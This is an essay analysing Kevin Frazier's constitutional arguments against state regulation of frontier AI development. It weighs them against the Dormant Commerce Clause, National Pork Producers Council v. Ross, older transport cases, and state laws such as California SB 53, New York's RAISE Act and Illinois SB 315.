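# Kevin Frazier on State AI Laws, the Dormant Commerce Clause and Federal Preemption

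## What limits does the Constitution place on state laws that reach beyond the state?

Kevin Frazier, an American legal scholar, argues that the US Constitution bars states from controlling how companies develop frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. Developers train one model for the whole country, so in his view a state that regulates its development also governs the residents of every other state, who had no vote on the rule.

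Frazier holds a fellowship in AI and law at the University of Texas and is affiliated with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, and the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group. In June 2025 Frazier defended a federal moratorium, a statute that would stop states from enforcing their AI laws for a set period. In *Preempting Fragmentation* (2025), an essay for the National Law Review, Frazier likened the moratorium to the founders' decision to centralize economic regulation. That September Frazier warned a House subcommittee about "parochial, unneighborly state laws" that could stall AI development. *The Obstruction Doctrine* (2026), published in July by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is the fullest statement of Frazier's views. In it, Frazier conceded that the usual constitutional argument against such laws had become less convincing since a 2023 Supreme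 Court decision about pork.

### The Commerce Clause and its unwritten half

The Commerce Clause gives Congress power to regulate commerce "among the several States". Its text does not limit the states, but courts have inferred a limit, called the Dormant Commerce Clause, which forbids state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce even where Congress has passed no law ("dormant" refers to Congress not having acted). The inference draws on the history of the Articles of Confederation, under which states put up barriers against one another's goods. *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, sets out the modern tests.

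The most obvious violation is discrimination, in which a state protects its own businesses by burdening out-of-state competitors. A law that clearly discriminates survives only if the state shows that it serves a legitimate local purpose that no neutral rule could serve as well. In *Great A&P Tea Co. v. Cottrell* (1976), for example, Mississippi had rejected milk from a Louisiana plant only because Louisiana had not signed an agreement to accept Mississippi's milk in return.

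Laws that treat everyone alike face a more lenient test called Pike balancing, named for *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A court upholds such a law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Wisconsin lost such a case in 1978 over its limits on truck length. The limits forced haulers to unhitch a trailer at the border and hire a second driver, and the state had no sound evidence that they made its roads safer.

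Some decisions went further and held that a state may not regulate commerce wholly outside its borders, whether or not the law favors local firms. Lawyers call this the extraterritoriality principle. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Court struck down a Connecticut law that made brewers promise Connecticut prices no higher than those in neighboring states. In practice, the law controlled what brewers could charge in those states. A complaint like Frazier's fits this principle best, but it is also the principle the Court cut back most in 2023.

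Preemption differs from all of these because it requires a federal law. Under the Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, in which Congress barred state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while also cutting back federal rules on those subjects. Preemption can therefore leave a field with hardly any rules, but only because Congress chose that. Under the Dormant Commerce Clause, judges can strike down state laws without any such choice by Congress, though Congress can overrule them by authorizing those laws. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, reported in June that Congress had stalled on AI regulation. With no general federal AI statute to invoke,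 a challenger to a state's frontier model law had to rely on the Constitution itself.

### *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*

In November 2018 California voters adopted Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs, or their immediate offspring, that farmers have "confined in a cruel manner". That includes keeping a pig where it cannot lie down, stand up, stretch its limbs or turn around. The ban applies wherever the farm is. California imports most of its pork, so most of the cost of new barns would fall on farmers in other states.

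The National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation, both trade groups, sued to block Proposition 12. They conceded that it burdened Californian and outside producers equally, which gave up any claim of discrimination. They argued for an "almost per se" rule, meaning a nearly automatic ban, against state laws whose practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. Alternatively, they argued that Proposition 12 failed the Pike balancing test. A district court dismissed the case, the Ninth Circuit affirmed, and the Supreme Court affirmed on May 11, 2023.

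The judgment was 5–4, but all nine justices rejected the near-automatic ban. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, read the older price cases narrowly. On his reading, those cases struck down statutes because they deliberately robbed other states' businesses and consumers of competitive advantages, and didn't establish that every effect across a border is suspect. He also pointed out that many, perhaps most, state laws influence behavior in other states, so the producers' rule would have threatened laws that everyone accepts as ordinary uses of state power. This reasoning is a serious obstacle to any argument that a law is unconstitutional because it changes what companies do nationwide.

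In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the justices split into several groups on Pike balancing because they disagreed on two questions. SCOTUSblog's docket page for the case lists who joined each part of the opinion.

| Justices | Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Can a court weigh that burden against the law's benefits? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
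| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Affirm |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Affirm |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Affirm |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Return the case for balancing |

Five justices thought the producers had adequately alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and six thought courts could apply Pike balancing. Only four held both views, so the producers lost. The four who saw no substantial burden reasoned that a pork producer could convert its whole operation, keep a separate line of compliant pigs for California, or leave the California market. They said that if some producers lost sales to others, that did not injure interstate commerce. Kavanaugh answered that California's market is too large for producers to abandon. The three who rejected balancing said that judges have no common scale for weighing money against moral objections to cruelty. Roberts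 replied that Pike protects free trade within the national market and that courts can apply it.

The rule against discrimination is intact, and Pike balancing survives. The Congressional Research Service concluded that future challengers will have to allege discrimination before a court weighs a law's burdens against its benefits. That seems too strong, because by its own count six justices accepted balancing for a law that nobody called discriminatory. Still, the majority urged "extreme caution" before judges void a democratically adopted law, and lower courts can be expected to follow that advice. Effects outside the state cannot invalidate a law on their own. Roberts suggested that "sweeping extraterritorial effects" might count as part of a Pike burden, but did not explain how much weight they would carry.

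Two other open questions matter for AI. The justices did not decide what happens when two states impose contradictory requirements, and other constitutional provisions might restrain a state with national reach. Kavanaugh named three: the Import-Export Clause, which limits state taxes on imports and exports; the Full Faith and Credit Clause, which makes states honor one another's laws and judgments; and the Privileges and Immunities Clause, which protects citizens of other states from discrimination. *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality*, an article in the Texas Law Review, doubts that these clauses are good substitutes, because courts have never applied the Import-Export Clause between states and the Full Faith and Credit Clause has lost most of its force. The article expects courts to keep relying mainly on Pike.

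Frazier's best argument for distinguishing the pork case is that a developer cannot maintain a separate model for each state the way a farmer can raise separate pigs. This argument helps only against a law that sets requirements for the model itself.

### What the state laws ask of developers

In the Cato paper, Frazier describes frontier AI governance as deciding who may build the leading models, how, and on what timetable. Some of the statutes fit that description much better than others. The table sorts the statutes' main duties by what they apply to.

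| Law | Training | Publication | Reporting and audits | Use or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Before training: cybersecurity, a shutdown capability, a written safety protocol | Redacted safety protocol | Safety incidents within 72 hours; yearly outside audit | Risk assessment before release; no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| California SB 53 (2025) | None | Safety framework; transparency report at release | Critical incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Only what the developer's own framework promises |
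| New York RAISE Act, text signed December 2025 | None | Safety protocol | Safety incidents within 72 hours | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | No technical duty; a filing and a fee before developing in New York | Safety framework; transparency report at release | Critical incidents within 72 hours; summaries of risks from internal use | The same filing and fee before deployment; the developer's own framework |
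| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | None | Safety framework | Significant incidents; yearly outside audit | Only what the developer's own framework promises |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Indirect: reasonable care against discrimination | Public statement; documents for business customers | Notice of discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days | Impact assessments, notices and appeals, owed by the businesses that use the system |

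SB 1047 is by far the best example for Frazier's argument. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, imposed duties that began before training, and would have let California forbid a model's release. Frazier stresses that it also reached any company doing business in the state, wherever its engineers and computers were. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so no court will ever rule on it.

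Its successor, SB 53, dropped most of this. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower" and described it as using transparency to ensure safety. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law requires developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents and extends whistleblower protections.

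New York made a similar retreat within a single bill. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred certain risky model releases, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The effective date is January 1, 2027, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50.

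The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the old article and replaces it. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heavier duties on developers with revenues above $500 million. These large developers must write and publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased models. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but it must comply with whatever it has published or face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

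One clause comes closer to Frazier's description. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the oversight office's costs. This is formally a condition on who may develop a model, but the statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The act also applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The clause therefore seems unlikely to change a training run in Texas.

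New York's and California's laws do not contradict each other either. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* calls their differences modest, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's 15-day deadline. IAPP's *The new frontier* attributes New York's quick alignment with California to the "Sacramento Effect", the tendency of California's rules to spread. The New York act's closing finding repeats, nearly word for word, a finding in SB 53 as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). These similarities weaken the claim that developers face irreconcilable demands, though Frazier can fairly reply that the worry is one state setting the pattern for everyone.

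Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditors check whether a company has followed its own framework, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains; New York had dropped a similar requirement during negotiations. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Akerman compares the statute to securities regulation because it requires companies to disclose information and leaves others to judge their models. Even the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank friendly to free markets, has endorsed this general approach.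 Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three states' laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

Colorado's SB 24-205, which the legislature postponed before it could take effect, is a different kind of law. It covered "high-risk" systems of any size that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent these systems from discriminating. A developer might have had to change its training data to comply, so the law could have affected a product sold everywhere. Most of its other duties fell on the employers, lenders and others who used the systems to make decisions about people in Colorado. A state that regulates those decisions is protecting its own residents from conduct aimed at them, and Frazier agrees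 that states keep the authority to do that.

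## Why does Frazier think states may not regulate how frontier models are trained?

Frazier's answer depends on a technical claim about how companies train AI models. He published the argument in August 2025 in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, and developed it a month later in written testimony to Congress, the *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025). Together the two texts make roughly this argument:

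1. A state's authority ends at its border.
2. States are equal, so a large economy or population gives a state no extra power over people elsewhere.
3. A developer cannot train a separate frontier model for each state. A training run may last several months, and no company can afford fifty of them.
4. A state rule that changes training therefore changes the model that the whole country gets.
5. People in other states never consented to that rule, because they cannot vote for the legislators who wrote it.
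6. Congress's failure to act does not give a state permission to govern the nation in its place.

Frazier concludes that rules for developing frontier models must come from the federal government. His argument depends most on the claim that companies can't cheaply train a separate model for each state. If a company could cheaply train a New York model for New Yorkers, New York's rule would affect only New York, and people elsewhere would have little reason to object.

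The legal support for equality among states is weaker than Frazier suggests. He cites *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), which struck down the formula that decided which states needed federal approval to change their election laws, and *Coyle v. Smith* (1911), which stopped Congress from dictating where Oklahoma put its capital. Both cases limited how the federal government may treat states, and neither concerned a large state whose laws affect its neighbors. *Kansas v. Colorado* (1907), a dispute over a shared river, is more relevant. Frazier's main historical example is the fee that New York once charged ships passing through its waters, but a toll on trade is quite different from a safety rule that applies equally to local companies.

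A different problem with the argument from consent is that it applies to far more than AI. Iowa farmers had no vote on Proposition 12, California's pork law, and the Supreme Court upheld it anyway. Iowans do help elect Congress, which can override California. Frazier responds that AI is distinct because a flawed state law could delay Americans' access to "the greatest driver of human flourishing we've yet to develop". Those stakes may be a good reason for Congress to act, but they don't affect whether people in other states consented to the law.

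Frazier accuses state legislators of a "savior complex" in responding to Congress's silence. The sponsor of New York's RAISE Act said the bill would protect "everyone in the city, state, country, and world" from extreme risks, and Frazier treats such statements as a tacit admission that a state is trying to regulate beyond its borders. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy 2025), an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, likewise argues that inaction by Congress does not let states fill the gap with sweeping laws. This is a fair answer to anyone who defends a state law only by pointing to Congress's failure to act. But states don't need Congress's permission to protect their own residents, and a sponsor's hope of helping outsiders does not expand what the statute requires.

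In his testimony, Frazier also makes the stronger claim that threats such as AI-assisted bioweapons place frontier models "squarely and exclusively" under national authority. He bases this claim on the Federalist Papers and legal scholarship rather than on a court decision.

### What Frazier would leave to the states

Frazier calls the development of frontier models "a national undertaking" but thinks states may regulate how people use those models within their borders. He encourages states to police unfair and deceptive practices, set standards for what their own agencies buy, and require disclosures in particular contexts.

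Frazier gave more detailed conditions for a valid state law in January in Law & Liberty's *Artificial Intelligence in the States* (2026), written with Antoine Langrée, a student of law and international affairs. FEE reprinted it as *Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2026). Frazier and Langrée's model is a quarantine, which applies only to people in the area or entering it, directly reduces a real danger to them, and restricts their liberty no more than that purpose requires. They think Illinois's rules on AI in hiring probably satisfy these conditions. They are less sure about an Illinois law that requires permission before anyone commercially distributes an AI-generated likeness, since it might require permission from people who live elsewhere.

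They consider California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act especially open to challenge, because these laws regulate companies before deployment and their benefit to residents is "diffuse at best". This is hard to reconcile with the testimony's approval of disclosure rules, which make up most of both laws. They also treat a widely shared risk as barely local, but a catastrophe that could happen anywhere could happen in New York, and the state has an ordinary interest in preventing it there.

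Frazier also does not always draw the line between development and use in the same place. In December 2025, according to a summary by the University of Texas School of Law, Frazier told Governing magazine that state rules on how companies train, evaluate *and deploy* models in effect set the standard for the nation. In the August essay, Frazier worries that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel for a user, will be much less useful if each state has its own rules on when they must identify themselves or how they may move around the web. Such rules concern use, and an agent could presumably follow different disclosure rules in different states. The difficult case is a single task that crosses state lines, such as a Texan's agent negotiating with a hotel in New York, because both states could plausibly claim that the use happens within their borders.

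### Is a model different from a pig?

The main obstacle to this argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the 2023 decision that upheld California's Proposition 12. In his testimony, Frazier distinguishes the case by saying that "a pig is a pig", whereas a model trained for one state's rules will differ from a model trained for another's. He argues that Proposition 12 did not force producers to change their entire production process or alter the product. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, an essay version of the testimony, he adds that farmers can build new pens for California, but a second frontier model is "a billion dollar undertaking".

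AI companies do differ from pork producers in that they have no inexpensive equivalent of separate pens when a rule concerns what data goes into a training run. But they still have the other two options that four justices pointed out to the pork producers. A company can follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, which is the outcome Frazier objects to, or it can stop selling in that state. Blocking users by location or billing address is technically easy. Losing California's customers would hurt AI companies, but the pork producers lost their case even though they faced the same problem.

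Leaving a state's market would not help a company that develops its models there. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco. If California told them how to develop models there, it would be regulating conduct inside its own borders, and Frazier's first premise would give them little protection, however far the effects spread.

Even if the pig comparison holds completely, it shows only that a training rule imposes a heavy burden, and a challenger would still have to win under Pike balancing. Farlow, in *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, a student post that cites Frazier, thinks a patchwork of state laws that halted AI development would almost certainly fail that test. That may be right, but a court ordinarily weighs the burden of the law before it rather than the combined burden of many states' laws.

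A footnote in the majority opinion helps Frazier more, because it leaves some territorial limit on state laws in place. In it, the Court distinguished *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), a case about an Illinois law on corporate takeovers. The Court said the Illinois law "directly regulated out-of-state transactions by those with no connection to the State", whereas Proposition 12 applied only to pork that companies chose to sell in California.

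Minnesota, for example, barred manufacturers from excessively raising the prices of generic drugs that reached consumers in the state. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2023), the state conceded before the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota that a Colorado manufacturer could be liable for a sale to a New Jersey distributor even if it did not know the drugs would reach Minnesota. The act also imposed a $500,000 penalty on manufacturers that withdrew a drug from the state to avoid the price rule. The court blocked enforcement in December 2023, and the Eighth Circuit affirmed in 2025.

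The drug case suggests that the wording of a training law could matter a lot. A state that bans local sales of models trained in a certain way is following Proposition 12, while a state that penalizes the training run itself, wherever it happens, is closer to repeating Minnesota's mistake. California's vetoed SB 1047 was closer to the second approach, because its duties began before training and therefore before any sale. Still, most frontier developers deal directly with users in the states that regulate them, which the drug manufacturers did not. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download is more like those manufacturers, since it cannot control where the model goes next.

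The majority also acknowledged that there may be constitutional questions about where one state's authority ends, and *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a memo by the industry group American Innovators Network, quotes that passage. In his August essay, Frazier looks for an answer in the three clauses that Justice Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, named in the pork case. These clauses might let Frazier avoid the Pike test, but one of them, the Privileges and Immunities Clause, looks especially unpromising for AI companies because the Supreme Court has long held that corporations are not "citizens" under it.

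### How much state law touches training?

Requiring a company to publish a safety framework or report an incident within 72 hours does not change its model. Compliance costs money, and customers everywhere may pay a little of it, but the company still trains one model and sells it in every state. A framework can affect development, but only through promises the company wrote itself. So even if training is indivisible, that may not matter much for the frontier laws already enacted.

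The claim is also too broad as a description of the technology. Frazier writes that training "is not a modular process", but developers spend most of a training budget on one long run and then use shorter rounds of training to shape the model's behavior. After release, they can also filter what users ask and what the model produces. A state rule about what a model may do for users in that state often need not affect people elsewhere, although a rule about training data would affect everyone.

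Minnesota offers an example of how one nationwide model can behave differently in one state. A state law that took effect on August 1, 2026 targets AI "nudification", the making of realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. According to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, xAI also disabled the capability for Minnesota users of its Grok model and added restrictions specific to the state. On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, and xAI appealed the same day. The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional, so the episode shows more about what is technically possible than about what states may legally require.

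In *American Library Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal court struck down a New York law against sending minors harmful sexual material online. The court reasoned that a website could not keep its content out of any one state, so New York's rule governed the whole country. Frazier applies the same reasoning to training runs, arguing that one state's rules on training would govern the whole country.

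The factual basis for *Pataki* has weakened. Law professors Eugene Volokh and Jack Goldsmith trace the change in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Dormant Commerce Clause and Internet User Protections*. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit found that a California captioning requirement was not extraterritorial, because CNN could turn captions on only for Californians. In 2021 the Sixth Circuit upheld Kentucky's limits on price gouging even though Amazon made its sellers set one national price. The court said Amazon had chosen that arrangement and could change it. Volokh and Goldsmith conclude that such cases depend on whether a company can tell where its users are and adjust.

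Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* applies the point to AI. It draws on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites and observed that the internet had changed since the 1990s. *Paxton* was a free speech case, so applying it to the Commerce Clause is the essay's own inference. The essay is persuasive about finished products, which AI companies already adapt to different jurisdictions, but it doesn't discuss training runs. It predicts that challenges will depend on "concrete evidence of infeasibility", which Frazier could most easily produce against a state rule about training data. A single training run also isn't quite like Amazon's single price, since a second run could cost a billion dollars and a price change would not have.

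### Florida's attempt to stop OpenAI

The best current example for Frazier is the lawsuit that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed against OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's consumer protection law over alleged harms from ChatGPT. In the complaint, he cites the millions of dollars a year that OpenAI earns from users in the state. On September 28 he went much further, asking for an order that would bar the company from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

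OpenAI could comply with the request about minors in Florida alone, because it concerns use there. The request about development could not be limited that way, since an order against building a model would keep that model from everyone, including people outside Florida, who did not elect Uthmeier. OpenAI could not escape the order by leaving the state, as with the penalty in Minnesota's drug law. Yet the claim alleges unfair and deceptive practices, which Frazier says states should police. His distinction between development and use would have to apply to the remedy a state seeks as well as to the law it invokes.

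OpenAI replied that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies, Walker and Lotz reported in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026). By then the company had voluntarily paused training of its most capable models. Earlier in September a federal judge had returned the suit to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). That ruling concerned which court should hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue that the order would violate the Constitution. The motion was still pending on October 1, when Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026) that the attorney general has broad standing under the state's consumer protection statutes. Having standing allows the attorney general to sue but does not determine how far an order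 may reach.

### Can courts enforce a doctrine nobody can define?

Frazier admits that the law on extraterritoriality is unsettled, and scholars have been blunter. Katherine Florey wrote that the Supreme Court's broadest statements "cannot mean what they appear to say", and Brannon Denning wrote that the doctrine lacks a limiting principle. As an appeals judge, Neil Gorsuch, who later wrote the pork decision, called the doctrine the "most dormant" part of the Dormant Commerce Clause. Frazier replies that "a lack of clarity is distinct from a lack of enforceability". He thinks the Constitution plainly limits what states may do to one another, even if lawyers disagree about which clause contains the limit.

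That is true. Courts enforce many vague principles, and they enforced this one in the drug case. But an unclear rule is most useful against extreme laws, such as one that applies to people with no tie to the state, and gives a judge little reason to strike down a borderline law.

Mason and Knoll (2024), in *Bounded Extraterritoriality*, which Frazier cites, try to supply the missing rule. They agree with Frazier that the limit belongs to horizontal federalism, the constitutional relations of the states to one another. They suggest borrowing a test from tax law. A court would ask whether two or more states would inevitably regulate the same commerce if every state claimed power on the same basis as the state whose law is being challenged. If so, the court could presume that the state had reached too far.

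This may be the best version of the pig argument. A cut of pork is sold to a consumer in one state and is subject only to that state's sales rule, but fifty states' training rules would apply to the single training run that produces a model offered nationwide. A state could answer that it regulates only the sale of access to its own residents, and that each of those sales also happens in one place. The result of the test would then depend on whether a judge sees the law as regulating the training run or the sale.

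## What is the obstruction doctrine, and does it avoid the weaknesses of the older argument?

By July 2026 Frazier no longer wanted his case to depend on the Dormant Commerce Clause, which he thought the pork decision had weakened. In the Cato paper, he proposes to rely instead on a rule that he says courts have applied for more than a century without naming it.

Under the three prongs of Frazier's "obstruction doctrine", a state law is unconstitutional if it closes off a national market, fragments a subject that needs a single national rule, or impedes a sustained federal initiative. Frazier distinguishes these obstructions from mere burdens, which make interstate business slower or more expensive. States may impose many burdens, but an obstruction damages what he sees as the preconditions of a working union, such as free movement of goods and services and protection from rules that other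 states' lawmakers wrote. The doctrine is attractive because a judge who found an obstruction could presumably strike down the law without weighing it against local benefits, a comparison that three justices in the pork case said judges cannot make.

Frazier says the doctrine gives Congress no new power, so a ruling against a state would not settle whether Congress may regulate the same subject. The doctrine also doesn't require a federal rule to replace the state's. If Congress lacks the power to act, the result is "no rule at all", and Frazier says the Constitution tolerates that. The Dormant Commerce Clause can leave the same gap, so this result is not legally unusual. But it fits poorly with Frazier's argument from consent. If a court struck down New York's RAISE Act and Congress passed nothing, New Yorkers would lose a rule that their representatives adopted, and no national majority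 would have chosen anything in its place.

### The bus line from Seattle to Portland

Frazier builds the doctrine on *Buck v. Kuykendall*, which the Supreme Court decided in March 1925. Buck, a citizen of Washington State, wanted to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland, Oregon. Oregon gave him a license, but Washington required a certificate that "public convenience and necessity" called for the service. Washington officials refused to issue one because a railroad and four connecting bus lines already covered the route. Buck sued the state's director of public works and lost in the trial court.

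The Supreme Court ruled for Buck in an opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis. He accepted that states may regulate their highways for safety and to limit wear, even if this places a reasonable indirect burden on interstate traffic. He gave three reasons why Washington's law was different. It controlled who could use the road rather than how they used it. It made state officials judge whether interstate service was adequate, which was a federal question. And it defeated Congress's purpose in helping to pay for interstate highways. Brandeis wrote that the law's effect was "not merely to burden but to obstruct" commerce. Frazier derives one prong from each reason.

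The third derivation is the weakest. In a companion case decided the same day, Brandeis ruled for a freight company in Maryland even though the roads involved had received no federal money. He explained that the federal aid statutes mattered because they showed that Congress wanted state highways open to interstate commerce. That helps Frazier a little, since a federal purpose can then extend beyond the roads Congress paid for. But Brandeis found that purpose in statutes, and Frazier's third prong doesn't require a statute.

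### Market access: Mississippi's milk and California's SB 1047

Frazier relies mainly on the Supreme Court's *Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co., Inc. v. Cottrell* (1976), the dispute over Louisiana milk, for the first prong. The grocery chain A&P had invested more than $1 million in a Louisiana plant, partly to supply its 38 stores in Mississippi. Both sides agreed that the milk met Mississippi's health standards, and Mississippi excluded it only because the two states had no reciprocity agreement. Frazier reads the decision as making access to the national market a constitutional guarantee.

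The Court applied Pike balancing, and Mississippi lost because its agreement did nothing for milk quality and would have admitted worse milk from any state that signed. Justice Brennan wrote that Mississippi could instead inspect the Louisiana plant, charge the company for the inspection, and insist on "its own, somewhat different, standards". But it could not shut out wholesome milk to pressure another state's government.

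This distinction is a problem for how Frazier treats SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. He calls it a first-prong obstruction because it would have made access to California's market depend on safety requirements that Congress had not authorized. But Brennan allowed states to make market access depend on their own safety standards. A developer in Texas could have entered the California market by meeting the same requirements as a developer in San Francisco. If that counts as closing a market, then so does Proposition 12, along with many ordinary product safety rules.

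Frazier adds that SB 1047's effects outside California were too predictable and substantial to dismiss as incidental. All nine justices rejected a very similar argument in the pork case. The better objection to SB 1047 is that it regulated training itself, which belongs under the second prong.

### National uniformity: Arizona's trains and New York's RAISE Act

The second prong has the best precedent. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), a railroad challenged a 1912 law that banned passenger trains of more than 14 cars and freight trains of more than 70. Longer trains were standard on the country's main lines, and some railroads ran freight trains of 125 to 160 cars. About 93 percent of Arizona's freight traffic and 95 percent of its passenger traffic was interstate. The law forced Southern Pacific to run over 30 percent more trains in the state, and it cost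 the two railroads crossing Arizona about $1 million a year.

Railroads also had to break up long trains before they entered Arizona and put them back together afterwards. Because convenient rail yards were scarce, Arizona's limit often controlled the length of passenger trains from Los Angeles to El Paso, Texas. Chief Justice Stone concluded that any regulation of train lengths had to come from a single body with national authority. He struck down the law even though Congress had considered a 70-car limit but not enacted one.

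A state law dictating what data goes into a training run would raise the same problem more severely. A railroad could uncouple some cars near the border, but a developer with one model would have to apply the strictest state's rule to every customer.

Frazier, however, uses the second prong against the RAISE Act. He argues that a developer cannot train models to satisfy New York, California and other states at once, but the act mainly requires disclosure and reporting.

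Stone's opinion left in place some states' "full crew" laws, which made railroads carry extra workers while a train was inside the state. The laws cost the railroads money, but outside the state they required little more than picking up and dropping off the extra workers at the border. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident seems much more like carrying extra crew than like shortening a train.

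*Southern Pacific* also depended on evidence more than Frazier's account suggests. The trial court found that limiting train length made rail travel more dangerous, because running more trains led to more collisions. Stone applied a balancing test, in which the decisive question was whether the law's safety benefit was too slight or doubtful to outweigh the national interest. Arizona could show almost no safety benefit. A state with good evidence that an AI training rule prevented disasters would be in a much stronger position.

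### Federal initiatives: Iowa's trucks

The third prong's main case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways Corp.* (1981). Iowa banned most 65-foot trucks with two trailers, which every other state in the West and Midwest allowed. Consolidated Freightways had to use smaller trucks, haul the trailers across Iowa separately, or drive around the state. After a 14-day trial, a federal judge found that the long trucks were as safe as the shorter ones.

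Frazier quotes a passage about the "federal interest in efficient and safe interstate transportation" and attributes it to the Court, but it comes from an opinion by Justice Powell that had only four votes, including his own. Three justices dissented. Justices Brennan and Marshall supplied the deciding votes because they thought Iowa was trying to push truck traffic onto its neighbors, which is protectionism. There was some evidence for this, since Iowa's governor had vetoed a bill to allow the longer trucks on the grounds that it would mostly help out-of-state firms.

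So no majority adopted the reasoning that Frazier needs, and a court today could probably reach the same result under the ordinary rule against discrimination. The passage also weakens his argument, because Powell wrote that without uniform standards from Congress, "some burdens associated with state safety regulations must be tolerated".

Frazier also draws support from *Raymond Motor Transportation v. Rice* (1978), where hauling companies sometimes avoided Wisconsin entirely to escape its truck limits. But Powell said the justices in *Raymond* weighed a safety purpose against interference with commerce, so it was another balancing case that the state lost badly.

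Frazier thinks courts can infer a federal initiative from decades of investment, without a specific statute. He considers the internet, the power grid and the physical infrastructure of the digital economy the modern equivalents of highways, and he counts the federal government's "intentional abstentions" as well as its spending. But if leaving a subject alone counts as an initiative, nearly any state law on a subject Congress has ignored could be said to impede one, which would leave the third prong almost unlimited. Frazier's example for this prong is New York's Climate Change Superfund Act, which would make fossil fuel companies pay $75 billion for past activities. He doesn't use the prong against either AI bill.

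### Does a new name help?

Frazier acknowledges the most obvious objection, which is that *Buck* is a Dormant Commerce Clause case, so the obstruction doctrine may also be weakened by the pork decision. He considers a comparison with *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in the name of economic liberty. The Court later abandoned the whole theory behind *Lochner*, and nobody could revive the decision by relabeling its reasoning. Frazier replies that the pork decision was much narrower, questioning one kind of balancing but leaving the principles of market access and uniformity untouched.

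Frazier is right that the older cases survive, but they survive as Dormant Commerce Clause cases. In *Buck*, right after its sentence about obstruction, the Court states that the Commerce Clause forbids such action. The obstruction doctrine is no stronger than these decisions if it only collects them, and it needs another source in the Constitution if it goes further. Frazier suggests the Privileges and Immunities Clause and the Guarantee Clause, which promises every state a republican form of government. But he calls the first "far from a reliable means" of restraining states and says that arguments from the second appear mostly in law reviews. He doesn't explain how combining them would make either one more reliable.

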